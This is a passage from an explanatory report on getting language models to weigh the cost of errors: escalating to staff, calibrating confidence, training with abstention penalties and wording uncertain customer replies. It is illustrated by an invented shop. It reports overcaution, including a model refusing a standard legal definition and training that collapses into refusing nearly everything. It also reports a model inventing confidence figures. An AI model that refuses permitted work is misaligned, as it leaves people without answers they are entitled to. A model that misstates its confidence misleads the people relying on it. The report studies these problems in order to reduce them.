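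The shop can test for this before launch by running a few hundred past questions about warranties twice, once telling the assistant that a wrong answer is twice as bad as a hand-over and once telling it that a wrong answer is 20 times as bad. If the assistant hands over about the same number each time, the stakes given in the prompt are having no effect.

### When the model knows its accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report the most encouraging results. They had models predict human decisions, as described earlier, and told them how accurate such predictions were in similar cases, which is the hardest piece of information to supply. In a separate step, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In some runs, the prompt added that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when the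 accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, neither stating the costs nor adding reasoning helped much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, which cancelled the benefit. Doing both improved its decisions by almost 17 points. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the costs alone, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users switch off its reasoning completely. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, against 250 for the others, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

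The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Each example showed how to calculate the expected cost of acting from the stated accuracy and compare it with the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases, including on a set of film recommendations that it hadn't seen in training.

Those results depended on the sentence that stated the accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

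Even 84% overstates how well the model does, because a made-up confidence figure often leads to the right decision when costs are extreme. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 0.98, and any figure from 75% to 85% leads to escalation. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 0.75, so almost every invented figure leads to acting, and only 48% to 68% of the decisions were correct. For the shop, this kind of fine-tuning would produce a model that does the calculation reliably but still needs a good confidence figure for each warranty answer.

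The same study shows why one correction to the prompt can't fix a model's confidence. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, described in the first section, was close to the truth only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy most in one group of loan applications and overestimated it most in one group of Wikipedia comments. An instruction to be more careful would lower its confidence in both groups, reducing its overconfidence about the comments but worsening its underconfidence about the loans. The shop could have the same problem with deliveries and warranties.

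### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much each test left the model to work out.

| Test | What the prompt supplied | What the model had to work out | Effect of stating the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Accuracy and costs | The calculation | Large, when combined with reasoning |
| Moon, with probabilities given | Accuracy and threshold | A comparison of two numbers | Almost none, in small models |
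| Kalai and colleagues | Threshold | Its own accuracy | More abstention, but too little at high thresholds |
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty | Its own accuracy and the threshold | Almost none |
| Lei and colleagues | A request to judge the consequences | Its own accuracy, the cost and the threshold | Uneven |

It is hard for a model to estimate its own accuracy, and it may be harder to estimate the cost of an error. When a customer asks "Does the warranty cover this?", the model can't tell whether the product is a cheap kettle or a laptop unless the system supplies that detail. It also has no information about what the shop pays its staff. The shop has these figures, so it gains nothing by having the model guess them.

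How much work is left to the model can't fully explain the results, since Moon's models failed at a simple comparison, probably because they were small and didn't reason. But in RiskEval, even models that reasoned at length ignored the penalty.

Asking for the decision separately may also matter. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked for it separately, after the prediction, while Wang and colleagues asked for an answer, a confidence figure and a decision in one reply. Moon cites earlier work in which frontier models made better decisions when asked only for the decision. An assistant that drafts a reply and then decides in a second step whether to send it should therefore do better than one that does both at once, though it will be slower and cost more to run.

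More reasoning can also make a model less cautious. Lei and colleagues switched reasoning on for four models while keeping the refusal hint in the prompt. All four answered more of the answerable questions correctly and refused fewer of the questions they should have refused. For MiMo V2.5, right answers rose from 60% to 74%, proper refusals fell from 82% to 58%, and the overall score dropped from 0.748 to 0.691, but GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score rose slightly. The drop in refusals fits the result for Qwen3.5-9B, which escalated less when it reasoned without knowing the costs.

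### Whether newer models do better

UtilityBench includes the newest models in any of these tests, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. All 20 models received the refusal hint and used little or no reasoning. Newer models often got more of the answerable questions right, but they weren't reliably better at deciding when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Their overall scores were almost identical, at 0.730 and 0.735.

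Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, because it was more cautious. One question asked which of four drugs a woman with trembling hands should take, without giving a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol picked a drug, while Gemini refused to answer. But Gemini also refused to say when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that GPT-5.6 Sol gave correctly.

Lei and colleagues compared the two models across subjects in which errors were, on average, more or less serious. Each model's tendency to answer or refuse seemed roughly constant, whatever the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol did well where errors were minor, and Gemini did well where they were serious. A shop that used one of them for every type of query would therefore answer too many questions about batteries or refuse too many about deliveries. Models also differ within a family. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-nano escalated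 half the time when its stated accuracy was 91%, while GPT-5-mini did so when its stated accuracy was 53%. Switching to a cheaper version could change how often the assistant escalates, even if the prompt stays the same.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors. A newer model may follow stated costs much better, and the shop's test with two different prices would quickly show whether it does.

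### Moving the decision into software

The alternative is to have program code make the decision instead of the model. The system identifies the query type, the model drafts an answer, and the shop calculates a confidence figure by one of the methods described earlier. The code looks up the threshold for that type and either sends the draft or hands the conversation over. Raising a threshold can then never cause the assistant to answer more questions, as it sometimes did with Moon's models.

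Wang and colleagues tried the idea on their own results. They took each model's stated confidence and applied the correct threshold outside the model. Scores improved for all ten. On the expert questions, at penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-mini from −0.54 to −0.09. (Wang and colleagues divide each score by the penalty plus 1, so that high penalties don't swamp the average.)

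All those scores were still below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The code applied the rule correctly, but it relied on inaccurate confidence figures. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89 on these questions, with a calibration error of 0.50. On the graduate-level science test, where its calibration error was only 0.06, it scored above zero even without the rule, which raised its average from 0.37 to 0.39. A software rule can't correct inaccurate confidence figures, so they need to be checked first.

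The shop also can't reuse a correction made for other questions, which is another reason to correct each query type separately. Moon recalibrated the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the threshold to another set. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than simply telling the models to answer or write "I abstain".

Stated confidence is still worth collecting. Lei and colleagues kept the models' answers fixed and ranked them by stated confidence instead of only separating answers from refusals. The score improved in every comparison, by 0.056 to 0.065 without the refusal hint and by 0.029 to 0.043 with it. The smaller gain with the hint suggests that a model's stated confidence overlaps with its decision to refuse but still adds some information.

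The shop's invented figures show how much a reliable decision is worth. In the earlier example, a confidence figure split the weekly warranty questions into two halves. The assistant should answer the first half, where it is right 98% of the time, and hand over the second, where it is right 72% of the time. Now suppose the model has the same information but decides for itself which questions to answer, and is equally likely to decide wrongly in either half.

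| Who decides | Right decisions | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 100% | $6,720 |
| Model | 87% | $9,965 |
| Model | 79% | $11,962 |
| Nobody: staff take every question | | $9,600 |

The 87% and 79% are roughly the best results DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got from prompting. Either would clearly improve on the baseline in their test, but in the shop both cost more than sending every warranty question to staff. Wrongly answering a question from the weaker half has an expected cost of $44.80, while wrongly handing over one from the better half wastes less than $5. The model would have to decide correctly about 88.5% of the time to match the cost of sending every question to staff.

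### A sample instruction for the shop

Software should make the final decision, but the prompt still matters, because the model has to write a usable draft, report its confidence and recognise a dangerous battery. The shop could use something like this:

> For warranty questions, use only the warranty terms supplied with the question, and name the clause that settles the case. If you need to know the product, the purchase date or the cause of the damage, ask. Otherwise, write a draft reply, even if a colleague should handle the question. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the draft is correct. Finally, recommend "send" or "hand over". A wrong answer costs about 20 times as much as a hand-over. Let this affect your recommendation but not the probability. If a customer mentions a battery or device that is swollen, hot, leaking or smoking, or a screen or case that no longer fits,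 send the approved safety message unchanged and hand over to the battery team. Do this even if the customer is asking about something else, such as a return, and however sure you are of the answer. Never say that the device is safe to charge or use.

The code sends a warranty draft only if the model recommends sending it and the model's recalibrated confidence is at least 0.95. If the recommendation doesn't improve these decisions, the shop can drop it and use the confidence figure alone. The model writes a draft even for questions that are handed over, because the shop needs those drafts to check whether the threshold is too high.

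The instruction states the cost of a mistake but leaves out the 0.95 threshold. A model that knew the threshold might report 95 whenever it was inclined to answer, especially since Kumaran's work suggests that self-reported confidence partly reflects readiness to answer. RiskEval provides some evidence that stating the cost doesn't distort reported confidence, which held steady as the penalties changed. Wang and colleagues never showed the models the threshold, so their results don't indicate whether revealing it would distort confidence.

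The battery instruction doesn't state a cost or ask for a probability. At $8,000 per error, the stated ratio would be 1,000 to 1, and nothing in these studies suggests that a model would respond correctly to such a number. The prompt is also only a backup to the fixed rule in code. With it, the model can still recognise the problem when a customer doesn't mention the bulging screen until a later message.

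### What developers ask of their models

The shop is instructing a model whose developer has already published rules on uncertainty. As the first section described, OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not overstate or understate its confidence.

These rules are too general to set a threshold. The Model Spec ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, any penalty for a wrong answer fits the ranking, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, including the shop's 0.20 for deliveries and 0.999 for batteries.

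The documents are more definite about honesty towards customers. The October 2025 Model Spec says that by default the assistant should not mislead the user by making false statements or withholding facts that would change the user's understanding. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets a company restrict what Claude helps with, but not turn Claude against the people it is talking to. Whatever the company's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information or point to the emergency services when someone's life is at risk.

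Under Anthropic's rules, then, the shop could forbid its assistant to discuss warranty claims, as long as customers learned they had to ask someone else, but it could not have the assistant deny a repair that the warranty covers. The instruction "Never tell a customer you are unsure" amounts to an order to present guesses as facts if the assistant also has to answer every question. This problem is less obvious because the instruction may look like advice about tone.

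Both documents describe what the developers intend, but a model may still follow a misleading instruction. The shop should check its prompts for such instructions itself, because the customer will hold the shop responsible for what the assistant says, and a tribunal may too, as Air Canada found.

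## Training a model to hold back when errors are costly

If prompting doesn't make a model take the cost of errors into account, training may. The fine-tuning in *Act or Escalate?*, described earlier, taught a model to compare costs but not to judge its own accuracy. Reinforcement learning can train both skills. The model tries each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The points for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining therefore shape what the model learns about holding back.

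### How the penalty sets the threshold

Developers can use the points scheme described earlier as a training reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for a wrong answer. The table shows the average reward for answering at two values of *λ*.

| Chance of being right | Average points at *λ* = 1 | Average points at *λ* = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −11 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −7 |
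| 90% | 0.8 | −1 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.6 |

At *λ* = 1, the model should give any answer that is more likely right than wrong. At *λ* = 19, the penalty that matches the invented shop's warranty prices, it should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers sets *λ* to 0, so guessing never lowers the model's score.

### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call training with this reward Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried prompts alone, but on 1,273 medical exam questions, 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never chose "I don't know", even when the prompt took away 100 points for an error.

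They then trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each with a different penalty. The task was to solve logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At *λ* = 1 it got about 3% wrong, abstained on 19.5% and solved 77.5%. It abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

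The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult school competition mathematics.

| Penalty *λ* | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

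The first step cut errors by almost half and lowered correct answers by less than one point. The step from 5 to 10 cut errors by another 2.5 points but lowered correct answers by 19 points.

Withholding many of those lost answers was still sensible. On the 878 problems where the model with *λ* = 10 mostly abstained, the model without a penalty got 75% of its attempts right, below the 91% threshold. But some abstentions were wasteful. The model with *λ* = 10 abstained 72% of the time on one logic puzzle that the model without a penalty solved on every attempt.

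### When the model learns to refuse everything

The puzzle model stopped answering altogether when trained at *λ* = 20, almost the same as the shop's warranty penalty. Some answers would have been worth giving even at that penalty, since the model trained at *λ* = 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can produce a model that hardly ever answers. A model usually starts by answering nearly everything. If its answers lose points on average, it can improve its score most quickly by answering all kinds of questions less often. Once it hardly ever answers, it rarely produces the right answers that could reverse the change. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,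 this pull fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero, so the run looks successful.

Researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B during training on 500 easy questions, which it got right at least 94% of the time when made to answer. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from a separate group of harder questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties for failing the hard questions had made it stop.

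The shop's prices create the same risk. If each query type has its own penalty, *E*/*H* − 1, an assistant that answers everything loses a net 2,200 points a week. Hijacked accounts and swollen batteries account for 7,200 points of losses but only 3% of contacts. If the shop sends both types to staff by a fixed rule and leaves them out of training, answering the rest earns 5,000 points a week, which removes the overall pressure to refuse.

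The model would still lose 2,400 points on warranty questions alone. The shop would need to check that the model kept answering the half of them that it gets right 98% of the time. If it learned to hand over all 1,200, the weekly cost would rise from $6,720 to $9,600.

### One model for several penalties

A shop with five error costs could train five models, but one model that followed a stated penalty would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems by stating a randomly chosen penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each prompt. The trained model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

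A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better, which suggests why the single model lost. If the single model ignores the penalty in the prompt, it still loses an average of 3.6 points per error, so it can get a decent score by learning one level of caution. It seems to have done this in training and mostly ignored the changing penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more success and identifies a fault in another team's earlier attempt. A common training method compares each response's score with the average for the same question, then divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain. Wrong responses score −1 at *λ* = 1 and −19 at *λ* = 19, while abstentions score 0 in both cases. The method converts both sets of scores to −1 and +1,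 so the size of the penalty is lost.

He and colleagues left out the division and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training. They stated the required accuracy in the prompt. As it rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. (Mohamadi and colleagues had already left out the division, so it can't explain their weak result. The uneven size of the penalties might.)

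The model adjusted to the target but did not always reach it. It fell short by an average of 1 percentage point on a reading test similar to its training data, but by 38 points on obscure facts. That difference gives the shop some reason to supply the warranty terms with each question instead of relying on what the model learned in training. The highest target used in training was 90%, which is lower than the shop needs for warranties, accounts or batteries.

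Another October 2026 study, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, also trained a model with the penalty for errors as an input. On hard competition mathematics, errors fell from about 79% to 9%, while the success rate dropped by only about 3 percentage points. One model can therefore adjust to different penalties, although the evidence comes from small models and mostly from exam-style questions.

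### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also leave the decision to software and improve the confidence figure instead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²

A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at that confidence, but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

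*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward has to score both correctness and confidence. If it scored only confidence, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other scoring rules for confidence have the same weakness even when a right answer earns a point. With a logarithmic rule, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error at zero confidence earns 0. Under Damani and colleagues' rule, the same honest attempt earns 0.25 on average.

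The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the passages so that the evidence was often incomplete. Expected calibration error fell to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary training, and accuracy barely changed (62.1% against 63.0%). AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.69. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so the reward reduced the error far more than the prompt did.

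This approach also avoids the collapse into refusal, because the model answers every question during training. Che and colleagues recommend a version that gives more weight to correctness. In their test, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They measured confidence from the model's internal activity, so a confidence figure in its written reply might work less well.

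The drawback appears at high thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained on Damani's reward with their own on the mathematics problems. The two performed about equally at *λ* = 1. At *λ* = 10, the first model, filtered by its stated confidence, answered 42.7% of the problems correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, while the model trained for that penalty answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% incorrectly.

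Coarse confidence scores may be part of the reason. A model that He and colleagues trained on Damani's reward reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. With scores like these, the shop's thresholds of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 would all let through the same answers, those with a confidence of 1. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem by building the reward from several thresholds, each set to allow as many answers as possible within a different error limit.

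### Claim-by-claim rewards at T-Tech

The experiments so far used questions with one checkable answer. Customer service questions rarely have one, and the obvious substitute, a human agent's reply, can be misleading. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at T-Tech, whose assistant answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. Staff can see records that the assistant can't, so a model that copies their replies may learn to promise a payment date it can't check.

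The researchers used a GPT-5.2 agent to split 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and check each one against the assistant's documents and customer data. The agent found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Editors and developers used the unsupported claims to find gaps. For example, they added the missing rule that a referral's status updates within 96 hours. The supported claims became the facts that a good answer should cover.

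The team then trained Qwen3.6-27B on 4,270 past conversations. Precision measured how well the evidence the assistant had looked up supported its claims, and coverage measured how fully it included the supported claims from the staff reply. The core of the final reward was

precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

A fully supported answer that covers half of the facts scores 0.65, while one that covers all of them with a precision of 0.6 scores 0.6. The full reward also added a small bonus for consulting the right documents and reduced the score for breaking support rules, missing the customer's need or running too long.

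The table shows results on 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to close without staff. A language-model judge flagged answers that made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a rule.

| Training reward | Text answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Conversations given a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
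| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Training for precision alone encouraged short, evasive replies that left parts of the question unanswered, while training for coverage alone encouraged the model to include everything a human might have said, whether or not it had evidence. Combining the two helped, but an early version still had 32.5% of its answers flagged. The largest drop after that, from 26.7% to 17.2%, came from penalising answers that broke rules already in the assistant's instructions. Later, penalties based largely on mistakes that professional reviewers had found lowered the figure from 12.3% to 8.1%.

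### The results with real customers

In an eight-day A/B test with about 17,500 conversations on each side, the trained assistant replaced a bot that followed fixed dialogue paths.

| Measure | Old bot | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with any advice error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
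| Average customer rating, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Staff time per customer fell by 30.4%. The small drop in ratings could be due to chance. In a separate sample of 722 conversation segments, reviewers found critical errors in 0.7%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.6%. The study does not report a critical-error rate for the old bot, so the fall in errors of all kinds is the better comparison.

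This is good evidence that automation and accuracy can improve together. But the new system also had better documents and tools than the old one, so the A/B test can't isolate the effect of the reward. An earlier nine-day trial comes closer because it included a version of the same model trained to imitate GPT-5.5's filtered answers. That version automated 82.2% of conversations and made critical errors in 3.1% of those reviewed. The version trained with the reward automated only slightly more, 84.4%, but made critical errors in 0.9% of those reviewed.

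Both versions met T-Tech's safety limit of critical errors in fewer than 5% of reviewed conversations. A single limit for all questions would not protect the shop, because battery questions are so rare that the assistant could get every one dangerously wrong and still pass easily.

The reward didn't penalize errors differently by query type either. The most serious kind of rule violation, such as telling an invited friend what bonus the inviter gets, reduced an answer's score by about 30%. No answer could score below zero, and a hand-over usually scored zero unless the customer seemed to want a person or the question needed no look-up. The model therefore learned to keep its answers close to the evidence, but the reward gave it little incentive to hand over a question when it was unsure. The shop could use the same method to improve its warranty drafts, then use its own thresholds to decide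 which ones to send.

### When the judge misses errors

A penalty works only if the judge notices the mistake. Suppose it misses a share *m* of wrong answers and rewards them as right. The penalty that the model experiences is then

(1 − *m*)*λ* − *m*

If the judge misses a quarter of errors, the effective penalty falls from 19 to 14 and the learned threshold drops from 0.95 to about 0.93. If it misses 90% of a particular kind of error, the effective penalty for that kind falls to 1, and the model is rewarded for answering whenever its confidence is above 0.5, even though the shop set the penalty correctly.

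Among 1,025 answers, T-Tech's judge caught 74% of those that at least one human reviewer had marked as wrong. When the researchers examined the disagreements, they found 103 substantive errors that the judge had missed and 40 answers where it had correctly flagged missing information that the reviewers had overlooked.

Judges also differed widely in how many answers they flagged. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final model's answers, while Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, flagged 1.5% of the same answers. All four judges tested rated this model better than the one trained by imitation. So a judge can be reliable enough to choose between two models but not to show that either is safe. Before training on a judge's scores, the shop should measure how many errors the judge misses in each query type, especially where errors are expensive.

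### When costs change after training

A model trained for one error penalty stays just as cautious when the penalty changes. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their mathematics models at every penalty. When an error lost 10 points, the model trained at *λ* = 1 averaged 0.23 points a question, and the model trained at *λ* = 10 averaged 0.39. When an error lost 1 point, the *λ* = 1 model did better, averaging 0.82 against 0.62 for the *λ* = 10 model.

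The shop's costs can change within a day. In the earlier example, a staff shortage raised the effective cost of a hand-over from $8 to $24, which lowers the warranty penalty from 19 to about 5.7. A model trained with the old penalty would keep handing over questions by the old standard and filling the queue. If the shop had instead trained the model to report an accurate confidence figure, it could lower the threshold in its code from 0.95 to 0.85 that afternoon and raise it again the next morning.

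New products or warranty terms are harder to handle because they can make the confidence figure itself wrong. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on, but 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks. That was less than half the ordinarily trained model's error, but still far too high for a threshold of 0.95. After a major change to its warranty, the shop should send warranty questions to staff until it has labelled enough new answers to correct the figure.

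## Wording uncertain answers and handing over to staff

So far, the invented shop could either send the assistant's answer to a question or pass the customer to staff. Other replies fall between these two options. Some give the customer a chance to catch a mistake, and others delay a costly decision until a person has looked at it.

### From a flat answer to a hand-over

Suppose the shop's warranty covers screen faults for two years but excludes damage from knocks and liquid, and a customer asks, "A line has appeared across my laptop screen. Will you repair it for free?"

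| Reply | Wording | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | "Yes, we'll repair it for free." | The shop's records settle every point, which is rare for warranties |
| Answer with its source | "Yes. Clause 4 of the warranty for new laptops says, 'We repair screen faults free for two years.' You bought yours in May." | One document settles the case, and the customer can see whether it applies |
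| Answer with its condition | "Yes, unless a knock or liquid caused the line. In that case you would have to pay." | The answer depends on one fact, and both outcomes are easy to explain |
| Clarifying question | "Has the laptop had a knock or got wet?" | The customer knows the missing fact, and it changes what happens next |
| Provisional answer | "The warranty probably covers this, but a colleague has to confirm it. Please don't pay for a repair before they email you, by 5 p.m. tomorrow." | The draft is probably right but below the threshold, and waiting is safe |
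| Hand-over | "I'm passing you to our repairs team, along with what you've told me." | The assistant has no usable draft, or the customer needs a person now |

Naming the source can help a customer catch an error that the assistant would miss. A customer with a refurbished laptop may notice the words "warranty for new laptops". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. Quoting the clause is therefore safer than adding a link. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who tended to prefer excerpts because they were easier to check. One said they probably wouldn't check a source when in a rush.

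A condition and a clarifying question both deal with a missing fact. The condition saves a round of messages, but the customer has to apply it correctly. Neither is enough if the customer doesn't know what caused the line. The assistant should then say that a technician has to inspect the laptop, and should state who pays if the technician finds damage.

A provisional answer still uses staff time, though checking a draft may take less time than a full conversation. Suppose a check costs $4, and a wrong draft costs another $8 because staff have to start again. In the weaker half of the shop's warranty questions, where 72% of drafts are right, the average cost is $4 + 0.28 × $8, or $6.24, compared with $8 for an ordinary hand-over. But the saving disappears if staff approve more than about 4% of the wrong drafts, because each wrong draft they approve costs $160.

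The customer also has to wait for the confirmation, so the reply should say what to put off until then and when the answer will come, rather than just adding "subject to confirmation" to a cheerful yes.

### Why hedging every reply doesn't help

Adding "This answer may be wrong, so please check it" to everything the assistant sends doesn't help customers decide which answers to check. If 565 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a customer who sees that line has a 5.65% chance of having a wrong answer, the same as before reading it. If the shop instead hedges only the 600 warranty answers in the weaker half, a hedged answer has a 28% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 4%, so the customer knows when checking is worth the trouble. Sounding certain in every reply is also uninformative, because the tone doesn't vary with the risk.

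*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which general hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving their accuracy. More detailed signals can also backfire. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. A display that marked uncertain relationships between ideas instead led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches.

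*U-Lens* (2026) points out that after noticing a warning, people still have to work out which uncertain parts matter and what to do next. A useful hedge gives them this information. For example, "I can't tell whether the warranty covers refurbished screens, so a colleague will check" is more helpful than "I may be wrong".

### How customers read "likely"

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The official range for "likely" was 55% to 80%, and people's best estimates averaged 73%. Across four phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", best estimates fell within the official range 59% of the time when people saw only words. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase raised that to 82%. A pop-up or a link to a table raised it only to about 65%, and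 fewer than half of the people given either one used it.

Official definitions differ as well. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% at NATO.

In *Lost in Translation*, Wilkinson (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says a refund will "likely" arrive by Friday, and quotes a researcher who says a model may use the word for an 80% chance while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The gap may be smaller, given the 73% average in the larger experiment. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. "Possible" had the widest gap, at about 51% for models and 37% for people. It is a poor word for a warranty reply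 anyway, because some people take it to mean almost no chance and others about even odds.

When models write, they may not use hedging phrases as they define them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) matched probabilities to the phrases GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. "I think" corresponded to 71% and "very likely" to only 36%. This result covers one older model and one dataset, but it is a reason to have software choose the hedge from a tested confidence figure instead of letting the model choose.

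For refunds and deliveries, the shop can base its wording on its records, as in "Nine in ten refunds like yours arrive by Friday, so yours probably will." Putting the number first seems to help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study in which "20% chance [unlikely]" produced answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one, while "unlikely [20% chance]" led people towards extreme outcomes.

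A percentage is less useful for a warranty question than for a question about refund timing, because a colleague can read the warranty terms and find the answer, while nobody can be sure when a bank will process a refund. The customer needs to know who will check the terms and when, more than they need to know that the assistant is 80% sure.

### Effects on trust and checking

Customers may also misunderstand the word "confidence". Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. The green "High Likelihood" badge that Wilkinson suggests could therefore discourage customers from checking answers when they should.

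Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each rated one sample chat about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some chats had no indicator, and others showed a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or sources with confident or doubtful wording. The indicators had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions of a chat, so it can't show whether customers would act differently on a real answer.

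In the interviews, people found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. They said they would stop trusting the system if it was highly confident in a wrong answer. For the shop, this is another reason to reserve plain, certain wording for answers that are well supported.

Clarifying questions have a less obvious side effect. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half the people answered two questions from the assistant before it made a recommendation. Two of every three recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke a requirement in the person's instructions.

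| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

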